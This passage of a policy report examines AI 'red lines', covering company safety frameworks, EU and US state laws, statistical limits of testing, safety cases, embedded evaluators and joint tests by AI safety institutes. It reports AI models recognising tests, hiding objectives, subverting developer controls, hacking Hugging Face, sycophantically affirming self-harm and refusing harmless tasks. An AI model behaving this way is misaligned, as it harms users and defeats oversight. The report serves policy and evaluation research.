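The timing of several changes is consistent with the objection. Anthropic excluded the insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the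 version it replaced, had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic gives other reasons for these decisions. It argued that insiders with the skill to steal a model were too few to affect the risks in question. It explained the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, saying that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The dates alone are not enough to conclude that either explanation is insincere.

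The July 2026 revision shows how much can depend on a definition. Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly accelerate research while other sources of progress slow down. If progress without AI would have fallen to a third of its former pace and AI tools triple it, the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable reading of the danger, but it means that a company could come to rely very heavily on AI to do its research without its rate of progress reaching the threshold.

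OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra is the best test so far of what a developer does when a model may have reached its highest threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. A model meets that threshold, which OpenAI restated in almost the same words as in 2025, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

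Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Astra was one reason for the slowdown. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is now publicly available.

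This episode counts against the strongest form of the objection. OpenAI applied the old wording to its own model, published the result and accepted a delay. But some Astra training continued under the new controls, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough to move on. The promise to halt "until we have specified safeguards" applies only until the company specifies them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it.

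A standards committee can deal with revisions to company frameworks fairly easily. It should copy the agreed wording into the standard, with its own date and procedure for changes, rather than refer to whatever framework a company currently publishes. A developer could then revise its policy without changing the test.

The third objection is to clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when its rivals do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. Google said in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

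Keeping safeguards stronger than the weakest rival's is a poor guarantee because standards can still fall in steps. If one company drops its safeguards, a second may lower its own to just above that level, and a third may follow. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition holds.

Anthropic's current policy makes two commitments about models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary. The likely case falls between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless.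 In that case, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to.

The clauses about rivals are therefore a good reason to make a merged line compulsory rather than trust a voluntary one. A legal minimum would bind careless companies too, and would provide some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's commitments depend on. The merged line is worth drafting as such a minimum, but governments should not present it as a red line or as proof that the industry has already agreed to one.

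### What the European Union requires

Legislators have so far required developers to have thresholds without specifying where they should be. One reason may be that the laws were partly based on companies' own safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, by its effects on matters such as public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's duties into more specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on the code to show compliance until the European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which could then take over much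 of the code's role.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take further measures before proceeding, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. The company writes the tiers and decides what is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

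The European code's fixed list of risks has already made a difference. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected that society could not be expected to handle the most extreme form of that risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain its compliance with the code and Californian law. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. A company that claims to follow the code cannot drop a risk on the code's list, even if it removes that risk from its own.

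### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. A chemical attack that seriously injured 200 people would be catastrophic under this law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves California's definition to separate compliance documents.

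California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers have to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. They also have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If the US project for a frontier-risk standard succeeds, developers would therefore have to address the standard publicly without a new California law, though they would not have to follow it.

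SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to comply with its own published framework. The developer can change that framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company close to its own threshold could therefore raise the threshold lawfully, and the public would have to judge whether its reasons were good.

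Incident reporting rules also have gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of California's rules with the EU's, which found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Under a threshold of 50 people per incident, three attacks that each injured 20 people would not count as a catastrophe, even if the same flaw in the same model enabled all three.

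New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This ban was not quite a red line, because a court would probably have weighed a model's benefits when deciding which risks were unreasonable. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it and brought the act close to California's law. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers.

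Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will need criteria. If developers keep writing their own thresholds, an audit can show whether a company followed its policy, but a company with a weak policy will pass more easily than one with a strict policy. A standard with a common minimum would be most useful for these audits.

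### Prohibitions in twenty middle powers

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. The mapping of middle powers covers the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions without one, including the EU, as of the end of July 2026. Prohibitions concerned uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they concerned the systems' capabilities. The researchers conclude that enforcement "waits on harm", because an authority can act against a forbidden use only after someone attempts it.

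The rules they found are also weaker than their number suggests. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas the researchers examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies set up to evaluate AI lacked the power to act on their findings.

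For these countries, it matters a great deal whether European requirements change the models themselves or only the paperwork. The researchers report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full documentation only in Europe, which costs little once the model is built. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model, and that making a different version for each market would be too expensive, so the code sets a worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. The second argument is more convincing for safeguards that a developer trains into a model than for filters, which the developer can switch on or off by country.

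The researchers argue that governments can close many of the domestic gaps before countries agree on which capabilities to prohibit. A country without a frontier developer cannot supervise training, but it can let its evaluation body bar a model from public contracts if the developer provides no test results. The country would then need a recognised test to ask for, and none of the companies' frameworks yet provides one that another laboratory could repeat.

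## Showing that a system stays within a red line

To write a repeatable test, a standards committee has to know what a developer is claiming about its model. The developer may claim that the model can't do the prohibited act, that it can but would refuse, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. For a red line on helping people make a dangerous virus, the developer might claim that the model knows too little biology to help, that it refuses such requests, or that a filter blocks its answer when it doesn't refuse.

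### Cannot, will not, or would be stopped

| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Capability tests on a version that does not refuse | Better prompts, tools or further training that bring out the ability |
| The model will not do it | Propensity tests, which give the model an opportunity or a motive, and logs of its everyday behaviour | A model that behaves differently outside tests |
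| Safeguards would stop it | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled testers | A new attack, or a thief who runs the model without the safeguards |

Monitoring after release bears mainly on the last two claims, though it can also reveal an ability that the testers missed.

A ban on an ability requires proof that the model lacks it, while a ban on an act lets the developer rely on any of the three claims: inability, refusal or safeguards. Inability is the most reassuring because it doesn't depend on refusals or safeguards working, but it is becoming harder for developers to claim. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. These developers have to rely on refusals and safeguards,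 which are harder to verify.

Tests are much better at exposing a breach than at showing that none will occur. One successful replication proves that an agent can replicate itself, but 1,000 failures may only mean that the testers used poor prompts. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but not that a model has no hidden objective. The Singapore agenda also concludes that current tests cannot rule out a particular harmful capability or behaviour.

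### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system breaks the rule in a share p of its tasks. The chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a violation to show that the rate is below one in a million. If each trial lasted 40 minutes, the limit in some of the Fudan replication tests, 1,000 machines would need about 12 weeks to run them all. A system that passed this test and carried out ten million tasks a year could still commit up to ten violations a year on average.

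If the tester sees one violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs 4.7 million trials. A developer might prefer to discard the result and start again. A standard should require the developer to report every run, because a bad system sometimes passes by luck. A system that breaks the rule at a rate of one in a million tasks has a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a violation. If the developer may run the test 14 times, the system has about an even chance of passing at least once.

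The formula also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Running the same 100 prompts 30,000 times each produces three million trials but reveals little about any other prompt. In AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST presents a way to estimate how accurate a model would be on questions beyond those in a benchmark, and how uncertain that estimate is. NIST applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

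No statistical method can make up for conditions that the test leaves out. Suppose an agent breaks the rule once in every 1,000 sessions that last more than a day, but the test consists of one-hour tasks. The agent may well pass all three million trials. If one real session in 100 lasts more than a day, its true violation rate is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the supposed maximum. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life because systems perform differently in controlled settings than in the real world.

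Monitoring after release largely avoids this problem because it observes the system on real tasks. But a monitor catches only a share d of violations, so n tasks without an alarm give an upper bound of about 3/(d × n) on the violation rate. If the monitor catches half of the violations, the bound is twice what it would be if it caught them all. The operator can estimate d by planting fake violations and counting the alarms. Monitoring also detects a breach only once it is under way, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

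### Why the calculation fails against attackers

Attackers search for dangerous prompts that ordinary users would find only by accident. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals. A test of three million random prompts would have a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who adjusts each prompt based on the model's last answer might find one within a few thousand attempts and then publish it. Anyone could then copy it and get past the refusals, so the violation rate in the original test would no longer show how often the model crosses the red line in use.

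The commentary *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* rejects purely statistical bounds for this reason, and says that developers need systems to behave robustly for essentially all human inputs. Developers are far from achieving this. Singapore AISI cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use.

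A standard can instead set requirements for how much work an attack must take. It might require that ten skilled testers, with a specified level of access to the system and 1,000 hours between them, fail to find a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards. Another laboratory could repeat the test, although its testers might be more skilled. Passing would give some assurance against a lone criminal with less time and skill than the testers, but much less against an intelligence service that can spend 100,000 hours.

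### Weak elicitation and saturated benchmarks

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability. When elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one. Better prompts or tools might raise the success rate to 20%, and a tester who didn't look for them would underestimate the danger even with thousands of attempts.

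A model may be able to behave worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Testers can get closer to the worst case by testing a version trained without refusals, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its weights. A standard should specify which of these steps are compulsory and how much time and computing power to spend on them.

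A standard could also provide for testing the evaluators. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water regularly receive samples whose contents only the organiser knows. Similarly, AI evaluators could receive a model with a deliberately hidden ability or objective. Those who fail to find it should not certify that other systems are free of such problems. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

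A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the maximum. If the benchmark measures a dangerous ability, a developer can no longer use it to argue that its model lacks that ability, and the score doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Adding harder questions helps only until models can answer those too. Some models also score well because they saw the questions in training. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that uses test data that models cannot have seen, initially for models that handle both images and text. Keeping questions secret protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check, so a standard might publish the method and let an official laboratory hold the questions.

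### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better, or perform worse, because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's output often included statements that it was being evaluated. According to Singapore AISI, Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

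Running more tests doesn't help detect a model that behaves well only when tested. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model would break the rule in real use but always behave in tests. A trustworthy model and a concealing one would both pass every trial, so after three million clean trials the auditor should still think the chance is 1 in 10. To change that estimate, evaluators need evidence that would differ between the two models. They can look for it by removing the clues that give a test away, or by examining what happens inside the model.

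One way to look inside a model is with a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those results are impressive in an experiment where deception is common, but if one answer in 100,000 were deceptive, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each deceptive answer. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu would extend voluntary testing agreements to include this access, but they accept that the science is not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

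### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of evaluators

The US government has begun to write guidance on the simplest part of this work, tests that a computer can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the voluntary draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently evaluate AI.

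Its practices fall into three groups: defining what the evaluation should find out and selecting benchmarks that suit that objective, implementing and running the tests carefully, and analysing and reporting the results. For a red line on hacking, an evaluator might first decide to test whether a model can break into a defended network, and so reject a benchmark that only measures general programming skill. The report would then need enough detail about the model, its tools and the uncertainty in its score for someone else to repeat the test.

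This would improve the evidence about what models can do, the draft's main focus, but would do less to show that a model will not do something or that safeguards would stop it. Guidance published in July by the international network of AI safety institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes adversarial safeguard testing. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A red-line standard could use AI 800-2 for its capability tests, but it would need other methods for safeguards and propensities, and another source for its pass mark.

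### Whether developers must prove compliance in advance

Stuart Russell and others think developers should bear the consequences of these gaps in the evidence. In a written statement to the US Senate, Russell said developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. He went further in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, where he asked for formal mathematical guarantees and said the alternative was having no computers at all, as in the novel *Dune*.

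The fullest version of the argument is in the commentary on the OECD's site. Fines and criminal penalties cannot deter an irreversible loss of human control, so proof that a system stays within the red line has to come before deployment. The developer should supply that proof, even if nobody yet knows how, since people should not have to run a substantial risk of extinction just because developers don't understand their own technology.

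The commentary gives two reasons why developers of current language models would struggle to show that a model stays within a red line. They cannot trace why a model produces a particular output, so they cannot make confident numerical statements about its behaviour. Even if they could, the analysis would probably show that the model crosses the line, because it learned by imitating people, who do many of the things that red lines forbid.

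Critics are right that the strictest version, which covers essentially every input, amounts to a ban on current models. A former frontier company researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Defenders can reply that airlines may not carry passengers in an aircraft that no regulator has certified, and people don't regard this rule as a ban on flying. Aircraft makers also meet safety targets they could not confirm by testing alone. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead analyse the parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

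AI developers cannot yet do that calculation, because nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Aviation regulators face a similar problem with software. They generally require a disciplined development process, stricter for more critical functions, rather than a failure rate. Nuclear regulation has also relied less on numerical targets than the commentary suggests. American regulators licensed commercial reactors under engineering rules for decades before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986.

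Both industries are therefore good precedents for making a developer justify its system before release, but weaker ones for requiring a mathematical proof that engineers do not yet know how to produce.

### Safety cases as a middle course

A safety case is a structured argument that some companies' frameworks already call for. It lets a regulator require a justification without prescribing its form. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and lists its assumptions. A reviewer then looks for the weakest part of the argument.

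Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI shows what this might look like for a red line on AI systems that undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
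- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim matters most, because clean test results and logs are weak evidence if a model could plan an attempt without anyone noticing. A list of test scores alone would not show that a reviewer who doubted the last claim would also have to give less weight to the middle two.

Safety cases can also expose overestimates of how much protection several safeguards provide together. Suppose a model's refusals, a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, which is plausible when a company builds them from similar models, one in 100 gets through. A developer that claims the smaller figure should have to show that attacks that defeat one safeguard usually fail against the others.

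OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is stricter than requiring a safety case only before release, and it addresses the damage an agent can cause while it is still in training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

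Developers write their own safety cases, which is a weakness because a company with a model to sell has little reason to look for flaws in its own argument. Two reviewers may also disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough. A standard can limit this discretion by fixing the overall claim, the highest acceptable remaining probability of a breach and the minimum effort in elicitation. It can also make the safety case lapse when the model gets new tools or further training. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit the weight of behavioural evidence, and a standard should likewise not let a developer support a claim about hidden objectives with behavioural tests alone.

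This is still less than the proof Russell wants. For the gravest red lines, a regulator could reject every safety case that depends on an untestable assumption, which would have the same effect as a ban. For a lesser harm, it might accept the assumption if the developer restricts who can use the model.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside their companies.

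Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It says evaluators need expertise and must be independent, holding no shares in the company and not relying on it for money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

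METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, the quantity on which a red line on automated AI research would probably depend. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves.

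Members of parliament cannot judge it either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter of 4 December headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that commercial secrets might justify keeping material from the public, but not from a committee that could read it in private.

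OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; it may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
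| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

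OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights, and adds that Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends.

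Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

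The companies also choose their assessors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an assessor might later work for a rival. But details of how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of the model's risk, so a company that alone decides what is secret can withhold the evidence outsiders need to judge that risk.

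A standard for assessors could settle many of these disputes in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published one, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work. For a red line, the assessor should also have the right to publish whether each requirement was met, was not met or could not be judged. That right has to cover models that the company uses only internally. Under Transluce's agreement, a breach by such a model would not appear in the public report, and the complete findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A red-line standard should require the assessor to send the complete findings to a regulator as well.

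## The international network of AI safety institutes

Several governments already test frontier AI through AI safety institutes or similar offices, ten of which cooperate in an international network. If a red-line standard needs a test that laboratories in different countries can repeat, the network is an obvious place to develop that test.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, after countries had proposed it at that year's Seoul summit. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

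### From "safety" to "measurement"

According to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's new name reflects its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, with the American one becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its title now includes "Super Intelligence" and its initials are CAISSI, in keeping with President Trump's announcement that he would officially rename AI, reported in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

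The new name suggests that the Network will report on what models can do and leave others to decide what is too dangerous. Unlike measuring a system's abilities, calling it safe implies a judgement about acceptable risk. In practice, the Network already worked this way. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) warned readers not to take its test results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

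The members also want different things from the Network. The British government presents its work as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Three joint tests

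The Network has published reports on three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 for the multilingual questions |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks, hacking | 10 |
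| July 2025 | Six unnamed models: two agents, two judges and two for hacking tests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 |

The first exercise is the most useful for anyone drafting a threshold. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same mathematics test and got scores more than five percentage points apart. They compared code and logs and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's result rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

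For the reading comprehension test, the three teams deliberately wrote their own prompts. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If a standard had set a capability threshold at 80, only the American institute would have reported that the model had crossed it. These were simple tests that leading models had nearly mastered. A test of hacking or replication involves many more choices, so the results could easily differ by more.

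In the second exercise, native speakers checked the automatic grading and found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers' judgements also varied, even though they had detailed guides. A standard that prohibits a given type of output in every language would need reviewers for each language and clearer grading rules than the Network had then.

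The third exercise tested two agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the better agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23%. The best results in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, reached about 99%, but that exercise used different models and tasks.

However, these pass rates are a poor measure of danger. An agent failed if it helped with fraud, but it also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools to complete it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A red-line test would have to count failures on harmless tasks separately, because they don't cross a red line. The samples were also small. Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language once, so a pass rate of 46% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

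The exercise also tested whether AI models could replace human graders. The two judge models' grades differed from human grades in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. In one case, a judge model's output described an agent starting a harmful task but still labeled the result an "outright refusal". When testing for a red line, leniency is the worse error because it records a breach as a pass.

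In the hacking tests, the institutes varied the settings to see which ones changed the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, which may have made the agents look less capable than they were. The institutes said their main aim was to learn about methods rather than about the models, and the exercise produced the kind of detail a test protocol needs but no verdict on any model.

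### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight areas of consensus and five open questions that the Network listed in February 2026. Members agree on practices that few evaluators would object to, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, publishing enough for others to repeat it, and reporting uncertainty.

The open questions are more revealing:

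- Should evaluators use risk models?
- What should they prioritise when money and time are short?
- Which methods and results should they keep secret?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, and not just the models inside them?

Two of these gaps are serious for red lines. First, a threshold set without a risk model is arbitrary, so institutes that have not agreed whether to use risk models are far from agreeing on thresholds. Second, the experiments at Fudan and Palisade showed that an agent's ability to replicate depends on its tools as much as on its model.

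Some members have since published their own answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's recommended that evaluators with few resources start by asking which decision a test will inform. The Network has not adopted these views as common rules.

### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is its first guidance document. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and addresses third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. They should work through these steps:

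1. Decide why the evaluation is needed, and define exactly which ability it should measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure that ability. Reject saturated ones, and check whether the questions may have been in the training data.
3. Design the protocol. Grade every model by the same criteria, but adapt the prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
4. Bring out the model's ability. Explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final result.
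5. Write the code in clearly labelled versions, so that others can trace each result to the version that produced it.
6. Run small trials before the full evaluation, and keep complete logs.
7. Look for errors, including models that cheat, models that recognise the test and faulty copies of a model.

Step four prevents evaluators from tuning their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, a mistake the Network calls one of the most common and consequential. But it also leaves fewer questions for that score. A benchmark of 100 questions leaves perhaps 25, and a score of 60% on 25 questions is uncertain by about 19 points either way. The Network presents its percentages for splitting the questions as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A red-line standard would have to set a minimum number of questions.

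The guidance excludes several kinds of work, most of which a red-line test would need.

| Excluded from the guidance | Where a red line would need it |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Self-replication and attacks on infrastructure, which take many steps and tools |
| Tests of safeguards | Any claim that refusals or filters would stop misuse |
| Propensity tests | Whether a model does something forbidden without being told to |
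| Studies of human uplift | Whether AI helps a novice make a weapon |
| Assessment by experts | Whether a model's plan for making a toxin would work |
| Building new tests | Dangers that no public benchmark measures |
| Interpreting results | Whether a score amounts to a breach |

The remaining evidence mostly supports claims that a model cannot do something, and only where software can grade the answers. For example, an evaluator could use the guidance to test a model's knowledge of virology, but not to find out whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help.

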